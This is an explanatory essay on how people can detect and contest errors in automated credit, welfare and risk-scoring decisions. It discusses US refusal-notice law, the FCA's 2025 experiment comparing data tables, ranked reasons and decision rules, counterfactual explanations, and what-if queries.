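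Models often use figures calculated from the recorded data rather than the data itself. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe how COMPAS collects 137 variables, condenses them into subscales such as "history of violence", and combines the subscales with the person's age to produce a score. Northpointe's documentation lists the questions behind each subscale but not how the answers are combined. A defendant could therefore confirm all 137 answers and still be unable to check the subscale values used in the final formula.

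Michigan averaged some unemployment claimants' quarterly wages to get weekly figures. Each quarterly total could be correct while the weekly figure was wrong, and Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error with annual incomes. A table that lists only the source data would look correct to these people, so it also has to show the derived figure, preferably next to the numbers it came from.

The answer to Question 19 is also hard to contest because it is an opinion. Aisha can use a letter to disprove that she has an open car loan, but no document strictly disproves that someone "appears" to have disciplinary issues. Rodríguez had a clean record for ten years, and most people will have less decisive evidence. It would help to label such entries as judgements and to state who made them and on what basis.

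Rudin and colleagues argue that an error is much harder to find in a complicated model than in a simple one. A person who receives 137 entries may well miss the wrong one too, so shorter formats are worth considering. Rudin and colleagues also identified many people with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores. They could not tell whether data errors caused these scores, but if some did, showing people their data would be unlikely to reveal the errors, since few people complain about a score that is too favourable.

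Other entries are accurate but belong to somebody else. In 2012 the FTC alleged, among other things, that HireRight, a company that runs background checks for employers, had included the wrong person's records in numerous reports. HireRight settled for $2.6 million. An applicant who sees only "criminal conviction: yes" in such a report knows that it is wrong, but to show that the conviction belongs to a namesake, she needs the court, the case number and the details that the company used to match the record to her. The company can't give her everything it holds about the other person, but it could tell her, for example, that it matched the name without comparing dates of birth.

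Missing facts are the hardest to notice, because a table normally lists only what the organisation has. Not all creditors report to the bureaus, according to FindLaw's *How to Dispute Credit Report Errors*, and bureaus don't have to add an account a consumer tells them about, though many will for a fee. The statutory right to dispute doesn't seem to fill this gap, because it covers the completeness and accuracy of items in the file, and an unreported account isn't in the file.

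The reason for a refusal can reveal missing information that the data alone would not. ProPublica reports that Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, had paid a mortgage for a decade before it disappeared from his credit history. When he tried to refinance his home and his car, lenders told him that he did not have enough years of credit. He said the bureaus refused to restore the mortgage. After ProPublica contacted Wells Fargo, his mortgage servicer, the company apologised and said it would investigate.

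## Choosing between a data table, ranked reasons and the decision rule

Lenders in the United States must give reasons when they refuse credit, as Abdul-Bey's lender did. A notice could give ranked reasons, also called reason codes, a table of all the lender's data on the applicant, or the exact decision rule. A large British experiment compared these formats, and ranked reasons did worse than one might expect.

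### What US lenders have to tell applicants

The American duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses without stating its reasons, she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

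The CFPB's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. If one factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to name it. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

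Aisha's bank would therefore have to give her debt-to-income ratio as a reason, but it would not have to disclose the 40 percent cutoff or the 52.5 percent ratio in her file. She would know from the letter which figure to check, but she would still have to work out that her real ratio is 30 percent, suspect that the bank had a different figure, and ask what it had counted as debt.

A lender that scores applicants on many factors must also identify the principal reasons for its decision, and the commentary accepts more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or for everyone who applied, and list the biggest shortfalls. Suppose Aisha's bank used points instead of a cutoff and gave her 10 for her debt-to-income ratio and 20 for the length of her credit history. If people who barely pass average 35 and 30, the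 ratio comes first, with a shortfall of 25 points against 10. If all applicants average 38 and 52, her credit history comes first, with a shortfall of 32 points against 28. If Aisha checks only the top item, she may therefore find the car loan under one method and miss it under the other.

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars that applied these rules to AI. The 2022 circular stated that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't specific enough.

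The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew that day while it reviewed them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

The duty to give reasons didn't depend on the circulars, though, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which are law. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The commentary also still instructs lenders to disclose the actual reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to her creditworthiness. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, told members of Congress in August that the duty covers decisions made with AI and that the mass withdrawal was not based on the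 guidance's merits. The group has an interest in that reading, but the text of the rules supports it. The CFPB did revise Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, the three major changes concern discrimination by unequal effect, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose lending programmes.

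States can also enforce the duty. In July 2025, two months after the withdrawal, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student loan company that used an AI underwriting model. Among other things, she alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate refusal notices that did not give specific reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) quotes her office's view that the notices prevented applicants from understanding their creditworthiness.

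The duty covers only credit. The National Consumer Law Center points out that a landlord or bank that turns someone away because of a consumer report has to tell them where the report came from, but not what in it counted against them.

According to the 2023 circular, refusal notices can help consumers improve their credit or get a lender's mistakes corrected. A short list of factors could work well for one of these purposes and poorly for the other. How it compares with counterfactual explanations as advice for reapplying is a separate question. The British experiment is more informative about noticing mistakes.

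### Four formats and five decisions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published the experiment as *Credit where credit is due* in February 2025. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults through an online panel and randomly assigned each to one of four explanation formats.

Each participant judged five applications for a credit card. They read a profile, to treat as a true description of themselves, and then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept or challenge the decision. The researchers warned them that the lender had used an algorithm that could make errors, and paid them for each correct answer.

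The algorithm was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts people by asking a series of questions such as whether they have had a late payment. The researchers built it from real credit files to predict who would miss a scheduled payment in the next 12 months. They then wrote one correct approval, one correct refusal and three wrong refusals:

- **Wrong input.** The lender's data shows a debt collection account from the past two years, but the profile shows none.
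- **Over-reliance on one factor.** The applicant really does have one collection account, and the model refuses them for that alone, despite an income of £180,000 and low use of their existing credit.
- **A neglected factor.** The applicant has made one late payment and is using 80 percent of their credit limit. The model refuses them without considering their income of £280,000.

Participants could confirm an error only when the input was wrong, by comparing the message with the profile. In the other two cases, they had to decide for themselves that the model's reasoning was poor.

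The formats differed in which facts they listed and how much they explained:

| Format | Facts listed | Importance and effect of each fact | Past applicants' averages and data sources | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data table | All six available to the model | No | Yes | No |
| Ranked reasons | Only those the model considered | Yes | No | No |
| Combined | Only those the model considered | Yes | Yes | No |
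| Combined with decision rule | Only those the model considered | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the wrong input, the data table had six rows, one of which was wrong. The ranked reasons had a single row, which listed the number of collection accounts, 1, as the most important factor and showed that it had reduced the chance of approval. The decision rule added that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 collection accounts, meaning at least one.

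The next table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly using the data table, and how many percentage points higher or lower that share was with each of the other formats.

| Decision | Data table | Ranked reasons | Combined | Combined with decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
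| Wrong refusal: over-reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong refusal: neglected factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Ranked reasons helped participants slightly with the wrong input but did more harm with the other two errors. Only 31 percent of participants who had the decision rule challenged the refusal that didn't take the applicant's income into account, compared with 51 percent of those who had the plain data table. No format significantly changed how people judged the correct decisions, so the data table didn't get its results by making people challenge everything. But this was a fairly easy test, because the correctly refused applicant had four collection accounts and was using 96 percent of their credit limit.

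The effect of the decision rule is the clearest result, because the two combined formats differed only in whether they included it. Adding the rule reduced the share of participants who challenged the wrong input from 95 to 93 percent, the share who challenged over-reliance from 71 to 59 percent, and the share who challenged the neglected factor from 36 to 31 percent.

### Why a fuller explanation might hide a mistake

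The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* summary acknowledges that the researchers hadn't expected this pattern. They offer one hypothesis for each half of it.

The error-salience hypothesis is that a wrong entry is easier to spot when there is less to read. That would explain why people did slightly better with one row than with six. The hypothesis wouldn't always favour ranked reasons, since they have more columns than the data table and would also have many rows if the model used many factors.

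The other hypothesis concerns confirmatory information. When people see how a model reached its decision, they may check whether it followed its own logic and forget to ask whether that logic is sound. The neglected factor illustrates this. The rule rejected applicants without collection accounts if they had a late payment, had paid off no more than 2 percent of their credit and were using more than 78 percent of it. A participant could find one late payment, 2 percent paid off and 80 percent used in the profile and conclude that the decision was correct, since nothing in the rule would prompt them to consider the £280,000.

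Both ideas are plausible, but Belton and colleagues state that they didn't design the experiment to test either. With ranked reasons, it seems at least as likely that participants missed the mistake because the lender's message left out the best evidence of it, the high income, and not because the ranking distracted them. The data table put that income in the message, next to the refusal and the much lower average for past applicants. The other three formats left it out because the model hadn't used it, so participants could see it only in the profile.

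The combined format doesn't settle this, because it also left out the unused facts. An experiment could, by testing a format that lists all six facts, ranks the ones that counted and marks the others "not used". If leaving out the income was the problem, people given this format should do about as well on neglected factors as those given the data table, and a row reading "Annual income: £280,000, not used" might help them do better. If the ranking itself misleads people, they should still do worse than those given the data table.

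This doesn't explain the harm from the decision rule, since both combined formats left out the same facts. The rule's wording may have contributed. "Greater than 0.5" is an odd way to describe a number of accounts. A lender could instead write "we refuse anyone with a debt collection account in the past two years", which some people might find harsh enough to object to.

### The best format depends on the errors

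The data table scored 82 percent overall and ranked reasons scored 79 percent, but these scores depend on the cases the researchers chose, in which one in three wrong refusals came from bad data. A lender with a different mix of errors would get a different result.

Let *s* be the share of its wrong refusals that come from data errors, and suppose the rest split evenly between over-reliance and neglected factors. Ranked reasons gain 2 points on the data errors and lose an average of 8.5 on the others, so they catch more wrong refusals overall only if

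2*s* > 8.5(1 − *s*)

which means that *s* has to be more than about 81 percent. For example, if 700 out of 1,000 wrong refusals come from data errors, people would challenge about 836 with the data table and 825 with ranked reasons. If 900 do, the figures are 892 and 902. The combined format with the decision rule never comes out ahead of the data table on this measure, because it gains nothing on data errors and loses heavily on the rest.

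The threshold is only a rough guide. The less rounded figures in the *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) give 78 percent. It would be 75 percent if all the other errors were over-reliance, and 85 percent if they were all neglected factors. It is also sensitive to the gain on data errors, and would drop to 68 percent if that gain were 4 points instead of 2.

A bigger problem with the calculation is that a person can challenge a wrong decision for the wrong reason. After each challenge, participants chose their reason from a list. When the input was wrong, only 69 percent of the challengers who had the data table said the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 80 percent of those who had ranked reasons. Some of the 92 percent who challenged that refusal had probably not noticed the wrong entry and thought that one collection account shouldn't lead to the refusal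 of an otherwise good application.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all participants who both challenged the refusal and named the right fault. For the wrong input, this is about 64 percent with the data table and 76 percent with ranked reasons. For the neglected factor, it is 31 percent with the data table and 16 percent with ranked reasons. For over-reliance, it is 15 and 9 percent, but these figures understate how many people identified the fault. Most challengers answered that the model had ignored something important, which is largely right because a model that relies on one factor ignores the others.

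On this stricter count, ranked reasons do better once roughly half of the wrong refusals are data errors. This threshold comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main results, but it means that the choice of format depends on how much the reviewer checks. If any challenge leads the lender to recheck the whole file, the person's reason hardly matters, and the threshold of about 81 percent applies. If the reviewer checks only the fault the person names, the threshold of roughly half is more relevant. The lender's message in the experiment was closer to the second case, as it warned that the lender could reconsider only if the person gave "a valid, appropriate reason".

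A lender would still need to know its own mix of errors, which it could estimate by rechecking a sample of refusals. Without that estimate, the data table seems the safer choice if the lender can use only one format and its reviewers are thorough. US lenders have to give reasons anyway, and adding the full data table probably makes sense for them, though nobody in the experiment saw that exact combination.

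### More confident and less accurate

Participants were most likely to say they had enough information when they saw the decision rule, the format with which they caught the fewest mistakes. With the data table, 62 percent agreed that they had enough information about how the algorithm had helped make the decision. That figure was 12 points higher with ranked reasons, 13 points higher with the combined format and 16 points higher with the decision rule. Confidence in disagreeing with a decision was also lowest with the data table, at 72 percent, compared with 78 percent with ranked reasons and 76 percent with either combined format. A lender that chose its notice by asking customers whether they had enough information would therefore pick the decision rule.

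The confidence result is a little less paradoxical than it sounds. According to the *Annex. Credit where credit is due*, the question was how confident people would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". After seeing a lender's rule, someone could reasonably feel better equipped to argue with the lender and also be less likely to notice an error. The question didn't have people rate their ability to find errors, so it can't show that they overestimated it. Their confidence could be useful if it makes people who have found an error more willing to file a challenge, but the experiment didn't measure that.

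Testing whether people understand an explanation does not reliably show whether they can catch the model's mistakes. About 67 percent of participants with the data table correctly identified the change most likely to get an application accepted, and ranked reasons raised this by 18 percentage points. Participants with ranked reasons better understood what influenced the model's decisions but were worse overall at catching its mistakes.

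The decision rule made people's understanding worse on another question, which asked how the lender made its decisions. Every message explained that the tool didn't make decisions on its own and only helped staff find risky applications. Of the participants with the data table, 46 percent chose the right description, compared with about 34 percent of those who saw the decision rule. The rule ended with an instruction to accept or reject the application, which may have led people to think the software decided. A person who believes that may not think to ask what the loan officer did.

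### From the experiment to a real notice

The participants had an easier task than Aisha. They had a correct profile to compare with the lender's message, while she would have to remember her debts or look them up. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes and had a financial reason to look for them. They didn't know that three of the four refusals they saw were wrong, but catching one mistake may have made them more suspicious of the next decision. Real applicants probably catch fewer errors, whichever format they receive. The differences between formats could be smaller or larger for them.

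The data was also unusually simple, with six facts, whereas COMPAS used 137. If the salience hypothesis is right, a very long data table would work less well for wrong inputs than this short one did, and a lender might need to put the most important entries at the top.

The ranked reasons in the experiment included the applicant's own figure for each factor, so a participant could see that the lender had recorded one collection account. The notice a US lender has to send can name the factor without giving the figure. The good results for ranked reasons when inputs were wrong therefore don't show that ordinary US refusal notices work as well.

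Each kind of error appeared only once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the particular story. The neglected-factor case is the least convincing. The applicant had a late payment, had paid off almost nothing and was near their credit limit, and many sensible people might refuse them a credit card whatever their income. The researchers labelled the refusal wrong because it didn't match their prediction of whether the person would miss a payment. Some participants who accepted the refusal may have disagreed with that prediction without overlooking anything.

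Every group received an explanation because the researchers thought, understandably, that asking people to judge a decision they knew nothing about would be uninformative. The experiment can therefore rank the formats, but it can't show how much any of them adds to a bare refusal. Participants might have challenged the over-reliance case just as often if they had seen only the profile and the word "rejected".

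The experiment also ended once participants had decided whether to challenge a refusal. They didn't have to write a letter, find evidence or wait for an answer, and no reviewer ruled on their challenges. This matters for the choice of format because some errors are easier to prove than others. A person with a wrongly recorded collection account can ask the lender to check it with the credit bureau, while a person whose income the model ignored has to persuade the lender that its policy is mistaken. If reviewers upheld challenges to wrong data three times as often as challenges to the model's reasoning, ranked reasons would lead to more reversals than the data table once about 59 percent of wrong refusals were data errors. If both kinds of challenge succeeded equally often, that threshold would be 81 percent.

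The decision rule may also be more useful at this later stage, once Aisha has found the car loan and has to show that it changed the outcome. A bank could therefore send the data first and provide the rule when someone reports an error or asks for it. That might avoid some of the harm the rule did in the experiment while still helping people prove their case, but it would need its own test.

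## Counterfactual explanations and what-if queries

The bank could tell Aisha what would have had to be different for her to get the loan, instead of sending her its data or its rule. A counterfactual explanation does this in a sentence, such as "we would have approved you if your income had been 5,250 a month". Software produces one by looking for the inputs closest to the applicant's own that get a different decision. The software only has to run the model on altered inputs, so the bank doesn't need to reveal how the model works.

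In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. They argued that people could contest a decision more easily if they knew which facts had contributed to it. Counterfactuals have since become the standard method for recourse advice, but it is less clear how well they help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues object that Wachter and colleagues never showed when a challenge based on a counterfactual ought to succeed.

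### Which data errors a counterfactual reveals

Suppose the bank has recorded Aisha's debts correctly but her income as 2,400 instead of 4,000. Her payments of 1,200 then come to 50 percent of her recorded income, and she would pass the 40 percent rule with an income of 3,000. If the bank tells her that 3,000 would have been enough, she will spot the mistake immediately, because she earns more than that.

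In the original error, Aisha's income is right but the car loan raises her payments to 2,100. The ratio would fall to 40 percent if her income were 5,250 (1,250 higher) or her payments were 1,600 (500 lower). Which change is smaller depends on how the software measures distance. One common method divides each change by how much that figure typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by 2,000 and payments by 400, the income change counts as 0.625 and the payment change as 1.25, so the bank's letter will mention income. Aisha knows she doesn't earn 5,250, so the letter gives her no reason to doubt the refusal.

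If payments typically varied by 1,000, the payment change would count as only 0.5. Aisha would then read in the letter that payments of 1,600 would have been low enough and, since she pays 1,200, would see that something was wrong. Whether she finds the error depends on a technical setting unrelated to it. Her true record is also a counterfactual, since the system would approve her on the correct figures, but the software searches for the nearest counterfactual and has no way to identify the false entry.

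When the explanation does concern the incorrect entry, Aisha also learns that payments of 1,600 would have been low enough, which she couldn't learn from the data alone. She then has good reason to think that the car loan made the difference.

### What the standard tools can prove

Finding an oddity in a model is easier than showing that it made the wrong decision about a particular person. Freiesleben and colleagues make this precise by defining two ways a decision can be wrong.

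Let *x* be Aisha's true data and *p(x)* the true chance that someone with that data repays. The bank wants to approve people whose chance is above a cutoff, τ, but it has only its model's estimate, based on the data in its file. Her refusal is **normatively contestable** if she would in fact have repaid. It is **epistemically contestable** if *p(x)* > τ, meaning her true data justified approval under the bank's own cutoff.

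Suppose the cutoff for approval is a 90 percent chance of repayment. If 93 percent of people with Aisha's data repay but the model put her chance at 86 percent, the refusal is epistemically contestable. If 86 percent is the right figure, the refusal is epistemically correct, even though 86 out of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. Those 86 refusals are normatively contestable, but nobody can tell in advance which applicants would repay.

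Below these, Freiesleben and colleagues place two weaker findings, which concern anyone whose data is similar to the applicant's:

| Level | What it means for a refusal | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The applicant would have repaid | Strong evidence that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemically contestable | Her true data justified an approval | Proof of wrong data; disagreement among equally good models |
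| Somewhere contestable | The system decides wrongly about her or someone similar | Counterfactuals; Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | LIME |

LIME and Anchors are two other popular explanation tools. LIME approximates the model near the person's case with a simple weighted sum, which shows whether each factor helps or hurts. Anchors finds a short list of conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same, even if other details change. Like counterfactuals, both tools suggest an error only when their results conflict with what people expect of a sensible decision.

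Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in German credit data on 1,000 people. They trained a large decision tree and chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The applicant had asked to borrow 1,344, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval, and LIME also indicated that a larger request helped.

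If these two amounts deserve the same decision, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues invented an example in which each applicant's score, from 0 to 1, equals their true chance of repaying. The bank should approve everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2 and would have approved her at 0.26. That small difference reveals an error, but the error is the approval at 0.26. The bank was right to refuse her, because she has a 20 percent chance of repaying.

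LIME proves even less. In the same invented example, the model's estimates fall as scores rise above 0.5, when they should rise. LIME would reveal this to an applicant with a score of 0.6, even though the model correctly approves everyone whose score is within 0.1 of hers. LIME can show that some estimate is wrong only if its weighted sum fits the model closely enough that the mean squared error is smaller than the variance in the contribution of the factor in question.

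With Anchors, the conditions that lead to a refusal conflict with a rule that people consider reason enough to approve. In the German data, a smaller tree refused all 83 training applicants who had certain kinds of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Ten of them also met a rule, based on savings and loan length, that the researchers assumed should lead to approval. If the rule is right, the tree is wrong about those ten, but not necessarily about anyone else.

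This last argument seems to have a gap. If the rule is right and Aisha meets its conditions, her own refusal is wrong. The counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues avoids this problem by using an applicant who doesn't meet the conditions. In practice, the harder task is to show that the rule is right. For example, large debts can outweigh a high salary, which many people would expect to be reason enough for a loan.

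### Proof, or a reason to look again

These results concern what a person needs to overturn a decision, which is much more than they need to get a review. The applicant who was 38 short of an approval can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but the bank would be unreasonable not to check it.

Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that an error on a nearby case is a very weak signal, because most models make such errors. This is a good reason not to reopen every case in which a tool finds something odd. But the signal's strength varies, and a reviewer can consider how close the altered case is, how strange the difference looks and how often the model's refusals are wrong.

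The German example is extreme on all three counts. The tree classified about 68 percent of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70 percent. Its published error rates imply that it refused about 70 of the 200 test applicants, and that about 37 of those refused were good credit risks. Only about 27 of the roughly 130 applicants it approved were bad risks. A reviewer who knew only that one of the two decisions was wrong would have reason to suspect the refusal first. But the researchers deliberately let this tree overfit and chose the closest counterfactual they could find, so most applicants would have a weaker case.

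The proof about counterfactuals also assumes that the person has nothing to add except a general expectation that similar people should get similar decisions. Aisha may have better evidence. If the bank writes that payments of 1,600 would have been low enough and she can prove that she pays 1,200, the bank could defend the refusal only by arguing that paying less than 1,600 would have hurt her application. Rerunning the decision with the correct figure would settle the dispute.

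### Factors that should not have counted

Huang and Grote examine three kinds of failure, including data errors and discrimination. A single counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. For example, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to contest a rejection without further proof about the model.

A person may not receive the counterfactual they need to contest a decision, because many can be true of the same decision and an employer can choose which one to send. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, which the software treats as the smallest change. He would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even though it isn't the smallest change, because race shouldn't have counted and measures of "smallest" are questionable.

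Software built for recourse is particularly unlikely to help Kenji, because it leaves out things people can't change, such as race. Huang and Grote also warn that an organisation may pick explanations that suit its own interests. Telling Kenji to get more experience would be accurate, but it would keep his attention away from his race.

Checking each protected characteristic separately can miss discrimination based on a combination of them. A system might still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no characteristics give 7 combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023. If the model has no field for race and relies on a stand-in, the applicant can test only the stand-in, and she still has to show that it stands for race.

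In the remaining kind of failure, a generally accurate model doesn't fit the individual, as with Yaojun, the vegan with too much iron. A counterfactual could show him that the hospital's model would not have predicted chronic fatigue if he weren't vegan. If he knows how diet, iron and his blood disorder are connected, he can explain why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. Otherwise, he might take the counterfactual as advice to eat meat, which would give him more of the iron he has to limit.

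### Letting people choose the question

Huang and Grote propose letting people run a limited number of what-if queries on the model. The person chooses the changes, so the organisation can't steer them towards a convenient explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar and argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may already cover it.

Aisha could first enter all her correct details, without using anything from the bank's file. If the system approves her, the file must contain an error that mattered, even if the bank has never shown her the file. She could then find the error by correcting half of the entries in the file at a time. If exactly one of 16 entries is wrong, this takes four more queries. Seeing the file would be quicker. She also has to query the version of the model that refused her, since a newer version might approve her for some other reason.

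Other queries could test whether a factor should have counted. If the system approves Aisha when she changes only her postcode, she has grounds to ask why the postcode mattered. But if it approves her when she changes only her length of employment from two years to three, she has learned only that this factor affects the result, and the bank may have a good reason for using it.

People may not know which questions to ask. Huang and Grote point out that Kyle Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and domain knowledge could help people choose their queries. Their employer would matter, because a case worker who worked for the bank might be reluctant to look for its mistakes.

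No what-if query can show how Aisha's rent history would have affected the decision, because the model has no field for it. Freiesleben and colleagues use a theorem to support considering such evidence. Under their theorem, using the evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the bank's estimates are the best possible both with and without it.

This holds for a cutoff of 50 percent but can fail for a stricter one. Suppose the cutoff is 90 percent and 100 applicants each have a 91 percent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and about 9 default. New evidence then shows that half of them have a 93 percent chance and half have an 89 percent chance. The bank now refuses the 50 with an 89 percent chance, about 44 of whom would have repaid, and approves the other 50, about 4 of whom default. It therefore makes about 48 wrong decisions instead of 9.

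The bank is still better off by its own standards. A 90 percent cutoff implies that a default is nine times as costly as turning away someone who would repay, and with errors weighted that way, the expected cost falls from 81 to 76. The theorem therefore supports looking at Aisha's rent receipts if errors are weighted by their cost, but it doesn't guarantee that more evidence will help applicants.

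### Copying, gaming and cost

The main objection to what-if queries is that people could use them to copy the model. A simple rule would be quick to copy. Anyone who could vary only the debt-to-income ratio could find the cutoff to within one percentage point in seven queries by halving the range each time. Copying a model with many interacting factors would take far more queries. Answers can also reveal private information about other people, and Huang and Grote note that methods for preventing this require a limit on queries.

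Limiting each person's queries doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can pool their results. If 10,000 refused applicants had five queries each, a competitor could collect 50,000 answers. The bank could reduce the risk by answering only "approve" or "refuse", without giving a score, and letting applicants change only their own files. Aisha could still test the car loan under both restrictions. It would be harder to justify refusing her that one test because of what thousands of people might do together.

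Banks also worry that applicants will game the model by changing whatever it rewards without becoming any more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that well-off people may be best able to do this. The worry is more serious for recourse than for contesting. If Aisha contests the refusal, finding figures that the model would approve isn't enough to get her the loan, because she also has to prove that they were true when the bank refused her. She could still use what she learned to misstate something in a later application, so the bank would have to check the facts, as it presumably does already.

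Cost is a stronger objection to case workers than to queries, because an expert's time is expensive and rerunning a model is usually cheap. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. That seems right for mortgages and welfare benefits but rather demanding for small decisions. The bank could spend less by rerunning the model itself whenever somebody disputes an entry and keeping case workers for people who suspect a less obvious fault.

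### Experiments on reapplying and understanding

The experiments on counterfactuals mostly concern recourse or understanding, so they are only indirect evidence about contesting. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared counterfactuals with ranked reasons in three experiments. Participants played career counsellors helping students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses and tried to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

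The counterfactual gave an example set of skills that would have been accepted, while the ranked reasons listed the three most important skills in order. In some tasks, students could finish the suggested courses in two semesters. In others, because of the timetable, following the counterfactual took three semesters, although another combination would have worked in two. The software that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable.

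| People analysed | Explanation compared with ranked reasons | Accepted: that explanation / ranked reasons | Average semesters with an awkward timetable: that explanation / ranked reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| 100 | Bar chart of each skill's importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| 102 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 |

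Showing people one counterfactual did not produce significantly more acceptances than showing them ranked reasons, and it led to slower plans when the timetable was awkward. In that case, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual. Since every successful plan took two or three semesters, about 90 percent of these took three, compared with 47 percent for ranked reasons. Most people followed the counterfactual. When it suited the timetable, their plans were slightly faster than with ranked reasons, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

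Offering two counterfactuals raised acceptances by about 16 percentage points, but the plans were still slower when neither suggestion fit the timetable. The averages cover only successful plans, so the speed of ranked reasons in that experiment has to be weighed against their lower success rate. In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the other format to ranked reasons.

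Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately left contesting out of their experiments. The rejections were correct under the model, and participants could succeed only by changing the student's skills. If people follow a counterfactual as closely when a decision is wrong, Aisha might start looking for a better-paid job instead of checking her file, but the experiments didn't test this. They also don't show that ranked reasons are better for finding errors, since a format can help with one task and hurt with the other, as in the British credit experiment.

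An earlier study, *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), tested ways to present a counterfactual by showing 252 people a series of mock loan refusals. Some saw a single acceptable value for each factor, such as an income of $854, while others saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013. People who saw ranges averaged 9.24 out of 12 on questions about the system, compared with 5.46 for single values. This large gap is not very surprising, because several questions asked about altered applications, and a range directly covers more of those. A range would also make it easier for someone like Aisha to see that her true figure already qualifies, provided the range was for the right entry.

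*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) found a less clear benefit when 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Only people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who had no explanation, and estimates did not differ significantly between types of explanation. When they had full information about a house, people who saw ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide for them. Like a process that seems fair, that trust could discourage a refused applicant from looking for mistakes.

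In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had refused them a home loan. They rated letters that suggested a change, such as earning 10 percent more, as fairer than letters that only gave a reason. The participants had no real finances to compare with the letters, so they couldn't have noticed a wrong record. Aisha might also appreciate such a suggestion, but with the car loan still on file, a 10 percent raise would only bring her ratio down to about 48 percent, and the bank would refuse her again.

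## Disclosing the model's general logic, error rates and comparable cases

Everything the bank has told Aisha so far concerns her own refusal. The bank could also disclose its system's general logic, including the factors, weights, training data and error rates. This would rarely help her find the car loan, but it can show that a rule is unlawful or badly made, or that the bank applies it inconsistently, which her own data can't show.

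Suppose the bank chose its 40 percent cutoff by studying past loans, but a software fault had dropped most of the borrowers who repaid from the data. The cutoff would be far too strict. Aisha's file could still be correct, and the answer to every what-if query would match the rule. To find the fault, somebody would have to look at how the bank arrived at 40 percent.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho uses Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, to pay for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Software sets each person's yearly budget. In 2011 the state told some participants that their budgets would fall. According to the complaint, which Courthouse News quotes, the cuts were as large as 42 percent and the state called its methods secret. The participants sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

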